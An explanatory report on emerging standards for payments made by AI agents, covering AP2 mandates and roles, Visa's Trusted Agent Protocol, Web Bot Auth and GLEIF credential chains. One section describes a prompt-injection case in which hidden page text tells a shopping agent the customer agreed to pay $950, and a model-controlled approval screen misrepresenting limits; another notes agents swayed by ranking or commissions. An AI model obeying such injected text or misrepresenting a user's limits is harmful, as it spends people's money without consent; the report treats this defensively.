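# Standards and governance for payments made by AI agents

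## What an agent payment is and what a framework would have to cover

An agent payment is a payment that AI software starts for a person or company, called the principal. The software may wait for approval of the particular purchase or act alone within limits set earlier. The agent provider is the firm that offers the agent to users, and it may not be the firm that developed the underlying AI model. Agent payments can use any payment rail (a system that moves money), including card networks, bank transfer systems, and ledgers for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.

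Visa and Mastercard have processed live payments by AI agents since December 2025, according to *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from GLEIF, the foundation that runs a global identifier system for companies. But there is no reference framework yet. Such a framework would be a shared description of the roles, messages, checks and rules that let independently built systems work together, and it would establish who is responsible for what.

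### An ordinary card purchase

Suppose someone buys running shoes online for $95. She picks the shoes, sees the total with delivery and tax, enters her card details and presses a button. The shop's payment page encrypts the details and sends them through a gateway to the processor, the company that handles the shop's card payments. Banks such as Chase list the processor and the shop's own bank, the acquirer, as separate parties, but one firm often does both jobs. The processor sends a request over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper her card. The issuer approves or refuses the request, as Lloyds Bank's *How online payments work* explains, and the answer goes back to the shop.

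The issuer may ask for more than a card number before it approves a payment. It can use 3-D Secure to check that the person at the checkout is the cardholder, often with a code or a fingerprint in a banking app. 3-D Secure is a specification from EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards. After approval, the two banks exchange the details of the transaction (clearing) before any money leaves the shopper's bank (settlement). RBNZ, New Zealand's central bank, describes settlement as the last of five steps in an electronic payment.

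Nothing in these messages describes what the shopper wanted. The issuer learns the card, the merchant and the amount, but normally not whether she meant to buy a size 38 or a 39. It never needed to know, because she was looking at the basket when she placed the order.

### The same purchase with an agent

Now suppose she tells an agent to buy the shoes when the price drops below $100, and goes to bed.

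The first problem is that an agent can pay with no one at the screen. EU and UK rules on strong customer authentication, which require banks to ask for two independent proofs of identity, assume a cardholder who can respond to a challenge in real time. *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, a report from the UK trade body The Payments Association, says that an agent acting on earlier instructions "does not fit that model cleanly". An agent has no fingerprint to scan, and if the shopper gives it access to her one-time codes, the codes no longer prove that she is present.

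Nobody sees the final price either. She agreed to a $100 ceiling, but that doesn't settle whether delivery is included, or whether she would still want the shoes if the shop had stopped accepting returns. A person settles such things at the checkout almost without noticing. In *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, Sfiris (2026) argues that human buyers act as a buffer by interpreting descriptions, noticing changes and confirming the basket. Without part of that buffer, an out-of-date stock figure can lead directly to an order. Sfiris is promoting a design for merchant software, but this observation doesn't depend on it.

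A framework would also have to cover the credential an agent pays with. Card numbers and bank logins are designed on the assumption that only their owner uses them, and GLEIF points out that contracts with banks may forbid customers to share them with third parties. Sharing them is risky because an agent that holds an unrestricted card number can spend at any shop that takes the card, up to whatever the issuer will approve, and so can anyone who steals the number from the agent.

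The best-known statement of the problem comes from the documentation of AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, an open specification that Google launched in 2025 and contributed in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards. It starts from the premise that authentication, authorization and liability all depend on a human who deals directly with a trusted interface. Remove the human and four questions open up:

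- What proof is there that the user gave the agent authority to make this particular purchase?
- How can a merchant or processor be certain that the request reflects what the user really wants?
- What protects everyone from an agent that misreads the request or invents product details?
- Who is accountable for a fraudulent or mistaken payment: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the network or the processor?

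Google wrote this to introduce its own solution, which is a reason to be skeptical of its warning that the industry will "inevitably" split into closed systems without a common protocol. Other sources support its diagnosis, however. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) finds the same weakness in e-commerce security, which largely relies on direct human interaction and consent at the moment of the transaction. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, also accepts that the assumptions behind traditional commerce "do not necessarily apply". PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange a record of what the consumer authorized.

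### From assisted shopping to payments between machines

Much of what is called agentic commerce involves no agent payment. In assisted shopping, software searches, compares and recommends products, and then a person pays at a normal checkout. The existing card system can handle this. The Payments Association expects the first wave in UK retail to look like this. Consumers seem to care about the difference. In research by PYMNTS, 56% would let an agent search and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize a payment.

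In a human-present purchase, the agent fills the basket and starts the payment, but the user sees and approves the final version. As in an ordinary online purchase, she can see the price and answer a 3-D Secure challenge. She still has to be able to trust that the screen shows the real basket, and the agent still needs a safe way to use her card.

In a human-not-present purchase, the user has approved only the limits. AP2's examples include the shoes and two concert tickets, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The ticket request is much harder because a program can compare a price with $1,000, but "close to the main stage" takes judgment. AP2 lets a merchant call the user back when it isn't sure it can meet the request. In a seven-country survey by the payment processor Worldpay, cited by The Payments Association, openness to delegating was highest for routine purchases under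 $100 and fell sharply above $1,000.

Many business payments also belong in this category. GLEIF describes a treasury officer who authorizes an agent to pay suppliers, subject to a fixed list of counterparties, a maximum amount per transaction and an end date. Companies commonly have one employee prepare a payment and another approve it, so the authorization may need more than one signature before the agent can use it.

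Payments between machines differ most from ordinary shopping. Software buys from software, often for tiny amounts, with no basket or checkout page. x402, a protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed, uses the web's "402 Payment Required" status code. A server responds to a request with a price, and the agent pays to get the data. In GLEIF's example, an agent that checks a company for a bank pays a registry or credit bureau for each query and gets back a signed data package. If such a payment settles in stablecoins, there may be no bank involved, and someone else then has to run the sanctions and money-laundering checks a bank would have run.

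### Hashes, signatures, credentials and tokens

Most proposals for closing the gap use the same few tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file or message. Changing one character of the message changes the fingerprint completely, and if the calculation is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second message with the same fingerprint. A shop and a bank can therefore confirm that they have the same basket details by comparing a few dozen characters.

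A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a message with a secret key, and that others can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone used the secret key to sign that exact message, but not that the signer read or understood it. This matters when the message is a mandate, the signed record of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy or pay.

A verifiable credential is a signed digital statement that lets the recipient check who issued it and whether it has been altered. A company might use one to state that a certain agent may pay its suppliers until the end of March. The signature is easy to verify, but the recipient may also have to check whether the company has since withdrawn the statement. On 23 June, EMVCo (2026) published a draft format for such credentials in card payments.

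A payment token is a substitute for a card number. Tokens already protect mobile and online purchases by keeping the real number out of circulation. They are useful for agent payments because each token can be restricted to one agent, one merchant, one amount or one week, so a thief could do little with a stolen one.

### Protocols, standards, network rules and law

People in the field use "protocol", "standard" and "rules" loosely, and it causes real confusion about what any given announcement has settled.

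A protocol specifies which messages the parties send, in what order and with which signatures. An industry standard is a specification that many firms have agreed to build to, usually through a body that maintains it and often with conformity tests. EMVCo's chip-card specifications are an example. Anyone can publish a protocol, and it can become a standard, but publication alone doesn't make it one. According to The Payments Association's May 2026 report, none of the agent payment schemes had yet become a UK standard.

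Card network rules are contracts. Visa or Mastercard writes them, banks accept them as a condition of membership, and merchants accept them through their acquirers. The rules determine, among other things, when a bank may reverse a disputed payment and who then bears the loss. The law binds even people who have signed no contract, and contracts cannot always override it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, for instance, stated in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.

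If an agent buys the wrong size, a protocol can preserve a signed record that the shopper asked for a 38, and a standard makes it likely that her bank can read that record. Whether she gets her money back depends on the network's rules, the shop's terms and consumer law. AP2's stated objective is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish who is accountable. A framework therefore has to go beyond the protocol and establish who covers such losses.

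Work on the technical layers is moving quickly. In August 2026, about two dozen firms formed a group to standardize authorization and risk management (Adams, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, 2026). In September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began joint work on identifying agents (The Straits Times, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, 2026). On 1 September, EMVCo released a draft framework for sharing records of what a consumer authorized, and took comments until the end of the month (EMVCo, 2026). The draft does not cover how to identify the agent or how to mark a payment as made by one, two fairly basic matters that EMVCo may address in later publications.

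### What UK merchants report

The most detailed evidence of how merchants see agent payments comes from a Payments Association survey of 100 senior finance, payments and risk staff at UK online retailers. The survey took place in the first quarter of 2026, according to a press release in The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire* (2026). The association's Merchant Working Group commissioned the report. The group includes retailers, but also Visa, Mastercard, ACI Worldwide and Revolut, which sell services that merchants who feel unprepared might buy. The report does not describe how the association recruited respondents, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

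In the report, 58% of merchants believe agents have already made purchases on their sites: 27% are sure, and 31% suspect it but can't confirm it. This is better evidence that merchants can't tell who is buying than that agents are buying. The report acknowledges that merchants have no standard way to recognize an agent's purchase, and that none of the new card or web payment schemes had produced meaningful volume in the UK. Some of what these merchants saw was probably ordinary automated traffic, or people who shopped with an assistant and then made the payment themselves.

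A further 72% "are preparing or planning", made up of 26% who are building something and 46% who are still planning. The most common obstacle was uncertainty about which technical standards or protocols to adopt, which 39% named. Lack of regulatory guidance (34%) and lack of budget (33%) were nearly as common.

Of the merchants surveyed, 41% said they were very confident that they understood the liability frameworks that apply. This rose to 55% among those with a formal policy and fell to 14% among those without one. Merchants were divided on who should pay when an agent told only to research options spends £2,000. The most common answer, at 24%, was that it depends on circumstances and contracts. Another 21% chose shared liability, 18% the AI vendor, 15% the payment provider, 13% the consumer and 9% the merchant. UK law has no settled answer to that case, according to the report, so it is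 hard to know what the merchants' confidence is based on.

### Ten requirements and a shorter checklist

GLEIF's September 2026 working paper contains the fullest list so far of what a framework would need. It derives ten requirements from business uses such as supplier payments, data purchases and cross-border settlement.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Verifiable organizational identity | Others can trace the agent to a real company or other economic actor through a globally unique identifier that no single platform controls |
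| Cryptographic delegation chain | Software can verify the authority that passed from the organization to the agent; the authority is specific, has a time limit, and can end immediately |
| Separate credential-time and runtime controls | A fixed mandate sets the scope of authority, and a separate check at the moment of payment covers whatever may have changed |
| Payment without credential sharing | The agent proves its right to start a payment without holding account logins or similar secrets |
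| Privacy-preserving settlement | Outsiders cannot read business relationships, volumes or timing from a stablecoin or other digital-asset ledger |
| Compliance disclosure on demand | Authorized auditors and supervisors can see selected details while the rest stays confidential |
| Data provenance | A signed record shows which data sources the agent consulted |
| Cross-platform interoperability | The agent works across rails and institutions without a new credential for each |
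| Non-repudiation and auditability | A tamper-evident record of the agent's actions and mandates is available for disputes and supervision |
| Sub-delegation controls | An agent that passes work to other agents can hand on only limited authority, with compatible records |

The organizations behind the list have a stake in it. GLEIF runs the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies companies, and a digitally verifiable version of it. The paper names both as the relevant infrastructure for the first requirement and proposes a new credential for agents that builds on them. The paper's credited contributors include people from Curvy and zERC20, which build tools for private transfers on public ledgers, and from Terminal 3, which develops security software for agents. All three firms' products appear in the paper as examples. GLEIF says the requirements came from the use cases and not from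 prior commitments to a technology. That may be so, but two of the ten concern confidentiality, and one of those applies only to digital-asset rails, since card networks don't make their transactions public.

The list also suits companies better than consumers. A woman buying shoes has no Legal Entity Identifier, and her bank already knows who she is. More seriously, the table has no rows for two of AP2's four questions. It doesn't cover agents that misunderstand their instructions or specify who bears the resulting loss. GLEIF leaves recourse, and how liability might depend on the quality of a mandate, for further work.

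With the overlapping entries merged and those omissions repaired, seven questions are enough to judge a proposal:

1. Can the merchant and the payment provider find out, as far as they need to, which person or company is behind the agent?
2. Can they verify what the principal allowed, for how long, and whether the agent may pass that authority on, and can the principal withdraw it at once?
3. Does ordinary program code test each payment at the moment it goes out, against facts that may have changed since the principal gave permission?
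4. Can the agent pay without holding an unrestricted card number or a bank login?
5. Is there a record good enough to settle a dispute, including the data the agent relied on, and who is able to read it?
6. Will it work with agents, merchants and payment rails that other firms built?
7. If the agent misreads the request, or a web page misleads it, what catches the mistake, and who pays if nothing does?

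## The parties and what each one has to check

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, from April 2026, gives the most explicit account so far of what each party must check before a payment goes through. It divides a purchase among five roles, each with its own duties. One firm can hold several roles, and any firm can hand its checks to a contractor, which then has to follow the same rules.

### Five roles in one purchase

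AP2 splits the shopper's permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle the payment.

A shopper wants running shoes for less than $100. Her *shopping agent* is the software that finds products, fills the basket and places the order. Before she goes to bed, it drafts the limits of the purchase and passes them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that all the parties rely on to show her the real terms. The trusted surface has to display the limits, confirm her identity (by fingerprint, say) and get her consent before it produces a signed mandate.

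When the price drops, the merchant signs the final basket and sends it to the agent. The agent takes the payment mandate to the *credential provider*, often a digital wallet, which supplies the means of payment. The credential provider must verify the signatures and confirm that the amount and the payee are within her limits before releasing a payment token for this purchase.

The agent hands the token and the checkout mandate to the *merchant*. The merchant checks that the mandate refers to the basket it signed and that the basket meets every limit on the goods. It is also responsible for its own stock figures, prices and discounts. Finally, the *merchant payment processor* must confirm that the token belongs to this basket. If a check fails, the agent gets a receipt with an error code.

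No single check covers the whole purchase. The wallet receives the amount and the payee but doesn't need details of the shoes, and the merchant doesn't need her payment limits. Both mandates contain a hash of the signed basket, so someone can match them in a dispute.

Much of this is unnecessary if the shopper approves the final basket herself. According to AP2, an ordinary checkout can often serve the same purpose.

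### Why a language model can't do the checking

In AP2, a role is "agentic" if a language model handles its messages or any of its processing. The shopping agent is expected to be agentic. The merchant, the processor and the credential provider may be too, so a shop could have its own sales agent that deals with the shopping agent. But all validation must happen in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. The trusted surface must not use a language model at all.

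Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a product page. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing it is "infeasible" at present, and therefore requires implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. This includes well-built agents from reputable firms, since they too may follow hidden instructions in a page they read.

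Suppose hidden text on a page tells the agent that the customer has agreed to pay $950. If another language model reviewed the order, the same text could mislead it too. A program that compares 95,000 cents with a limit of 10,000 cents would reject the order regardless of the text. The approval screen needs even more protection, because a model that controlled it could show the customer a limit of $100 and send a limit of $1,000 for signature. The signature would be valid, and every later check would pass.

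All this limits the damage an agent can do, but the agent can still buy a bad pair for $99. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of an earlier version of AP2, makes the general point that correct cryptography does not guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy.

AP2 forbids an agent to use the same open mandate for a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. The shopping agent itself has to follow this rule, which is odd because every other party must treat that agent as an attacker. Wallets, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. The AP2 documentation assigns the duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is presumably a slip, since elsewhere it suggests putting deterministic code in front of the agent's signing key.

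### The parties outside the five roles

The number of roles varies by source. The overview in the AP2 documentation adds "Network and Issuer" as a sixth entry, and *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) models seven roles, including an optional payment network.

In version 0.2, a card network that takes part must check the payment mandate just as the wallet does. The issuer still approves or refuses the payment, but the specification gives it no mandate to verify. The merchant's side can choose to attach a signal that an agent was involved. EMVCo's September draft would help the issuer by letting it look up the shopper's authorization through shared "Intent Services".

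The agent provider matters most when someone has to sign for the user. AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, an outside body, which could be the user's bank, gives her a digital credential, and the other parties trust that body to make sure she consented on screen. This body acts as an identity provider, though AP2 doesn't use that term. In the second, the agent provider shows her the terms on its own screen and signs with its own key, which the agent must not be able to access. The second is simpler, but every merchant and wallet provider has to decide which agent providers to trust.

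Model developers and marketplaces have no role of their own, though a marketplace would presumably act as the merchant whenever it signs the basket. GLEIF reports that Thomas Hardjono of MIT counts five entities with separate legal and financial obligations: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud company whose servers run the agent, the startup that offers access to the payment rail, and the bank that holds the account. He considers the obligations of each unclear by default when software starts the payment. The cloud company may end up holding the agent's signing keys, which could then be stolen from it or obtained by court order.

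### A company's agent or the user's own

GLEIF describes the relationships among four parties: the developer, provider, user and agent. In its main example, a developer creates an agent and licenses it to a provider, such as a payment intermediary. The provider uses the agent to serve its customer, and the customer authorizes the agent to act. The provider already knows the customer and has a contract with her, so she knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. The drawback is that the provider, which chose and configured the agent, may also profit from what the agent does.

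GLEIF also mentions the alternative, where the user picks an agent and delegates authority to it directly. This should give the user more say over whose interests the agent serves. But the merchant then has to deal with software from a firm it may have no contract with, acting for a customer it may not know. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, asks how a merchant will know who placed its next order.

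That question has become more urgent this autumn. Meta has reported that 10 million people in the US downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, that shopping was the most common use, and that purchases averaged more than $200. Meta's figures, as Birch relays them, don't show how often Muse made the payment itself. According to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026), in October Meta and the AI company Sierra were working with Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and others on an open standard for these interactions.

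Neither arrangement guarantees that the agent will choose what is best for the user. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from "The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce" Webinar* points out that systems can log identity and consent, but nobody has yet formally defined or measured loyalty, the duty to act in the consumer's best interest. Ginny Fahs, who directs product research and development at Consumer Reports, cited studies in which an item's position on the page swayed agents. An agent swayed this way can still stay within every limit its user set.

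### Who knows what, and who checks it

The fourth column below follows AP2 version 0.2. The last column lists duties that AP2 omits or makes optional and that no common standard yet covers. The law may still impose some of them on particular firms.

| Party | What it knows | What it can control | What it must check | Duty not yet assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The request, and what shops showed it | Choice of shop and product | That an earlier attempt failed before it reuses a permission | Passing a permission safely to a second agent |
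| Agent provider | The user and the conversation | The agent's model, tools and instructions | The user's consent, if it signs for her | Loyalty to the user |
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model's general behavior and updates | Nothing | Confirming that the running model is the one the user authorized |
| Trusted surface | The exact terms on the screen | What the user sees before she agrees | The user's identity and consent | Keeping a shared list of screens that deserve trust |
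| Credential provider | The user's means of payment, the amount and the payee | Release of the payment token | The payment mandate and its limits | Always rejecting a permission that someone uses twice |
| Merchant | The basket, stock, price and terms | The offer, and whether to accept the order | The checkout mandate and its limits | Calling the user back when the request is vague |
| Merchant payment processor | The token, the amount and the basket's hash | Whether to process the payment | That the token is for this basket | Telling the issuer that an agent was involved |
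| Card network | The transaction, and the payment mandate if it receives one | Network rules and tokens | The payment mandate, where it takes part | A common procedure for using mandates in disputes |
| Issuer | The cardholder's account and payment history | Approval, refusal or an extra identity check | No mandate; its usual fraud and identity checks continue | Comparing the purchase with what the user asked for |
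| Identity provider | Evidence of who the user or company is | Issue and withdrawal of credentials | That the screen obtains consent, if others rely on its credential | Vouching for the agent as well as the person |
| Marketplace | Competing offers and sellers | Ranking and access | The merchant's checks, if it signs the basket | Telling agents which rankings sellers paid for |
| Regulator | What firms report or must hand over | Licenses and penalties | Nothing under the specification; the law sets its duties | Setting how long each party keeps its mandates |

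Most of the gaps come before or after the payment. Nobody checks how the agent chose, and once the payment is made, the parties have evidence but no agreed way to use it. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out that AP2 establishes who authorized a purchase but doesn't define escrow, reimbursement or dispute resolution. Jalpesh Chitalia of Visa, which is adding agents to its network as a new kind of participant, argued at the Consumer Reports event that rules would be very important for holding parties accountable.

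### When one company holds several roles

AP2 allows a single company to play all five roles, provided it takes on the responsibilities of each. The ordinary examples in its documentation combine fewer roles. An agent provider may have its own approval screen or wallet, and a merchant may also supply the payment credential.

Suppose one company provides the shopper's agent, her wallet and the marketplace where the agent buys the shoes. That company's agent drafts the limits, and the company displays them on its own screen and signs them with its own key. Its wallet then verifies the company's own signature, and its marketplace confirms that the basket is within the limits. Every check passes, and the purchase may be fine, but the issuer may see only the card, the merchant and the amount, as it did before agents existed.

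Different combinations remove different checks:

- **Agent provider and trusted surface:** no outsider confirms that the shopper saw and accepted these terms, unless an independent credential issuer vouches for the screen.
- **Agent provider and wallet:** no outside wallet can withhold the token when the agent goes over budget or uses a permission twice.
- **Agent provider and marketplace:** no outside merchant tests the basket against her limits, and the company earns money from what its own agent picks.
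- **Merchant and processor:** no second firm confirms that the token matches the basket. This worries me less than the others would suggest, because an independent wallet has already checked the amount and the payee.

Under AP2, the checkout mandate, which records what a shopper allowed the agent to buy, can come from the shopping agent or the merchant. If one company is both agent and merchant, the shopper's bank has to ask for this evidence from the company she is complaining about.

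Deterministic checks are still useful inside a single company because they stop a hijacked agent regardless of who owns the code. But they don't address the company's own incentives, since an agent that chooses shoes for their high commission doesn't exceed any limit.

In ordinary online shopping, one company often fills several roles. A large marketplace may sell the goods, store the card and process the payment. This has advantages, such as fewer firms handling the shopper's data and one place to complain. But the shopper still chooses what to buy, which is an independent check on the company. That check is lost if the company's own agent chooses for her.

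One remedy is to move the approval screen elsewhere, for instance to the bank's app, the phone's operating system or the browser. AP2 supports this but doesn't require it, even when one company holds all the other roles. Another is to have an outsider run the runtime policy check, the test in program code of whether a payment may go ahead at that moment. GLEIF compares five candidates for that job:

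- The buyer's bank is regulated and fits the existing chain of liability, but banks have been slow to build for agents.
- The payment rail could check quickly, at the cost of concentrating trust in its operator.
- An identity network would be neutral, but none does this at scale.
- A specialized payment startup could move fast, though it would duplicate work that others already do.
- A company could run the check itself and keep the most control, which is unrealistic for small firms.

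GLEIF notes that each candidate has reasons to want the job, and names itself as a possible identity network. For a consumer who pays by card, the issuer looks like the strongest choice when it is independent of the agent provider, because it already decides whether to approve each payment. It would first need to receive details of what the shopper authorized and what the agent put in the basket.

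## Identifying the agent and the person or company behind it

Checking an order is of little use if nobody knows whose order it is. When a piece of software requests running shoes, the shop may want to know which program sent the request, which company operates that program, and who it is acting for. These are separate questions, since a shop can be certain that an order comes from a well-known shopping agent without knowing who the customer is, or have solid proof of the customer's identity without knowing what software is presenting it.

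Even all three answers together don't show that the customer agreed to this purchase, so proof of authority has to come from a mandate. *PCM* (2026), a paper on messages between agents, mentions the protocol ANP, whose specification warns that authentication alone does not imply business authority.

### How Visa's protocol gets an agent into a shop

Websites have long recognized automated visitors by the name the software reports and the internet address it comes from. Lohe and Allen of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, write in *Securing agentic commerce* that anyone can fake both. In *From bot to buyer*, Visa's product chief, Forestell (2025), writes that even legitimate agents often set off fraud filters, because merchants spent decades tuning those filters to catch activity that doesn't look human.

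Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to replace these clues with digital signatures. It works like this:

1. The agent provider registers the agent with Visa. If Visa approves it, a directory that Visa hosts lists the agent's public key. The provider keeps the matching secret key.
2. The agent signs the requests it sends to the shop. The signature covers the shop's web address and the exact page. It comes with a start time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key, and a nonce, which is a long random value that the agent uses only once.
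3. The agent adds a tag to show whether it has come to browse or to pay.
4. The shop, or a firm such as Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the key. It confirms that the signature hasn't expired, that the nonce is new and that the tag is valid. Then it rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed and tests the signature against it.
5. The shop decides whether to admit the agent. Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's bot filters and firewall.

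Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes checking the signature as the merchant's main task, but a merchant that uses Cloudflare can let Cloudflare handle all of step 4.

The agent can also tell the shop whether the customer already has an account there and pass on payment details, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. *Legal Context Protocol*, a third-party guide, reports that the agent signs this information with the same secret key it uses to sign the request. If so, the shop mostly relies on the agent provider's word for who the customer is, unless the information includes a credential that someone else signed.

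The signature identifies whoever holds the secret key, not the language model behind the agent. A provider could replace the model and every signature would still pass verification.

Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). It is less clear how many merchants check the signatures. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that the card networks' agent identification works only where a merchant has adopted it. In November, Visa extended its European test program from banks to merchants and payment firms, and more than 85 companies joined at the start. One of the main things they are testing is how to recognize a trustworthy agent, according to medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer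 und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026).

### Web Bot Auth and copied requests

Visa built its signature method on Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed and an IETF working group is now drafting. The IETF writes many of the internet's technical standards, including RFC 9421, a finished standard for signing web requests that Web Bot Auth relies on.

In Web Bot Auth, an operator can publish its keys on its own website, and each request names that website. *terms.txt* (September 2026), a proposal for paid access to web pages, uses Web Bot Auth this way. The site that receives a request fetches the operator's keys once and keeps a copy. It learns which web domain is behind the request without needing any card network's approval.

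Visa adds agent approval, its own directory, the tags for browsing and paying, and the customer's details to a shared method of signing requests. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same method with a separate directory, so there is already more than one list of approved agents. American Express plans to build on the method too. The first version of Visa's specifications applied only to Visa's own network, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, but Visa promised to align it with work at the IETF, EMVCo and elsewhere.

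The nonce and the time limits protect against replay, in which a thief copies a signed request and sends it again. If a thief resends the agent's request for the shoe page to the same shop, the shop finds the nonce in its list of recent ones and refuses the request. If the thief sends it to another shop or page, the signature doesn't match. If the thief waits until the shop has cleared its list, the signature will have expired.

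This last protection works only if the shop stores each nonce for at least as long as the signature is valid. That is an hour in Lohe and Allen's example, while *terms.txt* sets a limit of five minutes. With a shorter limit, the shop has fewer nonces to store, and a thief who intercepts a request has less time to deliver the copy before the original. Lohe and Allen's example also carries the general Web Bot Auth tag instead of one of the two shopping tags, so it would fail one of the checks listed in the same post. Even small mistakes like this can stop independently built systems from working together.

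None of this helps if someone steals the secret key, or tricks the agent itself into asking for the wrong thing.

### Know Your Agent

Banks have to establish who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". David Birch and Jelena Hoffart adapted the phrase in a 2025 article, *Know your Agent*. As GLEIF summarizes it, they argue that banks will soon need an industry-wide way to verify who an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. Consumers already use agents, so banks and merchants will have to adjust. Birch and Hoffart suggest that digital wallets could hold proof of both the person's identity and the agent's permissions. They also want agents to verify the businesses they deal with. For example, an agent that buys credit data should check that the seller is a real credit bureau.

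They found no standard way to identify an agent uniquely or to control its access. Catena's *How AI Uses Money*, a summary of a 2025 talk, goes further, saying that agents have no agreed standards for identity, authorization, policy, payments or audit. Catena is building a financial institution for agents, so it has a reason to say that standards are missing. Its claim was slightly overstated even then, since the same post lists AP2, which already proposed a way to prove a user's authorization.

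A natural next step would be a registry where a shop or bank could look an agent up. The registry in the sample code for Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) is fairly thin, with public keys and some descriptive data. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity should bring together six things, each of which can go out of date:

| Entry | What a shop or bank could do with it | What would make it out of date |
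|---|---|---|
| Operator | Find the company to contact or sue | A sale of the agent to another company |
| Service endpoint (the agent's web address) | Reach the agent | A change of host |
| Model or software version | Recognize a version with a known fault | Any update |
| Wallet authority | See which funds the agent can use | A canceled card or a new spending limit |
| Permitted tasks | See whether payments are among them | New instructions from the user |
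| Past behavior | Judge how reliable the agent is | A new model that behaves differently |

Two of the entries, wallet authority and permitted tasks, don't really belong in a shared registry for consumer agents. If ten million people use the same shopping agent, there are ten million different sets of permissions. Each user's permissions have to be sent with that user's requests.

According to GLEIF, the January 2025 paper *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South, Samuele Marro, Thomas Hardjono and colleagues, separates authentication (confirming who someone is), authorization (establishing what they may do) and auditability (letting every party verify that nobody has altered the claims and credentials). It also recommends that agents identify themselves openly as AI. In the shoe purchase, authentication would connect the agent to the shopper, authorization would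 limit it to shoes under $100, and auditability would let her bank confirm both afterward.

South and colleagues compare two ways to identify an agent and the person or company behind it. OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, is already widely used, but a user whose agent deals with six services may have to sign in for each one. With verifiable credentials, the agent could show all six the same signed statement, and the services would depend less on one central provider. Each service would still have to decide whose signatures to trust.

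### From company to officer to agent

For companies, GLEIF proposes extending an existing chain of credentials. For example, a finance chief might want an agent to move spare cash between currencies until the end of March, up to €500,000 per transfer.

The chain of credentials starts with a digitally verifiable version of the company's Legal Entity Identifier. A second credential shows that a person is the company's finance chief. She then issues the agent an Agent Mandate Credential, which sets out the type of transaction, the maximum amount, the permitted counterparties and the end date. The agent's identifier is tied to her key log, a signed history of the keys she uses, so anyone who checks the agent can trace it back to her.

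To move €400,000, the agent sends the payment instruction to the company's payment provider with the whole chain attached. The provider confirms the identities of the company and the officer, checks that she hasn't withdrawn the mandate, and compares the transfer with the limits. It then makes the payment with its own access to the payment system, so the agent never holds a bank login. If the agent requests €600,000, the provider refuses. In both cases, the agent's signed log records what it did.

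This would be an improvement on giving software a password, but it is still a proposal. Nobody has defined the credential's exact data format, and GLEIF's September 2026 paper describes the credential in two ways. The main text treats it as the agent's identity and puts the limits in a second, linked credential, while an annex puts the limits in the credential itself. Payment providers also have no standard interface for receiving and checking the chain. GLEIF calls such an interface the critical condition for adoption. A company would also need a way to transfer its agents when the finance chief leaves.

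The chain identifies the company very well and the software hardly at all. GLEIF considers three parties that could vouch for the software:

- The cloud provider could sign a statement of exactly which program is running. It is closest to the facts, but would first have to join GLEIF's system.
- The company could sign such a statement itself, using data that cloud providers already make available. GLEIF prefers this option, although the company would then be vouching for its own agent.
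- A specialized service could do it for many companies, which adds one more firm that everyone has to trust.

GLEIF also worries about the cost of checking so many signatures. Verifying a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond if the data is already in memory, but several seconds if the verifier has to fetch it all. At 28 million consumer purchases a day, the first would require less than one server and the second would require thousands. GLEIF suggests that for tiny payments between machines, the cost could approach or exceed the payment. This seems too strong for the x402 payments it cites, which average about $0.39, since a few seconds of computing costs a small fraction of a cent. The delay of several seconds may be a bigger problem. Using stored data avoids it, but the verifier may then miss a recent change to a permission.

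### European business wallets

WE BUILD, a consortium whose members include Bosch, Ericsson, Google Payments and Visa Europe, has a similar aim. On 27 February 2026 it published an informal discussion paper, *Trusted Identities for AI Agents*, which proposes extending the trust framework of the EU Business Wallet to agents. The wallet, still under development, is meant to let companies hold official credentials and present them digitally. Under the proposal, an agent could act "safely and accountably" (as quoted by GLEIF) for a person, a business or a public body.

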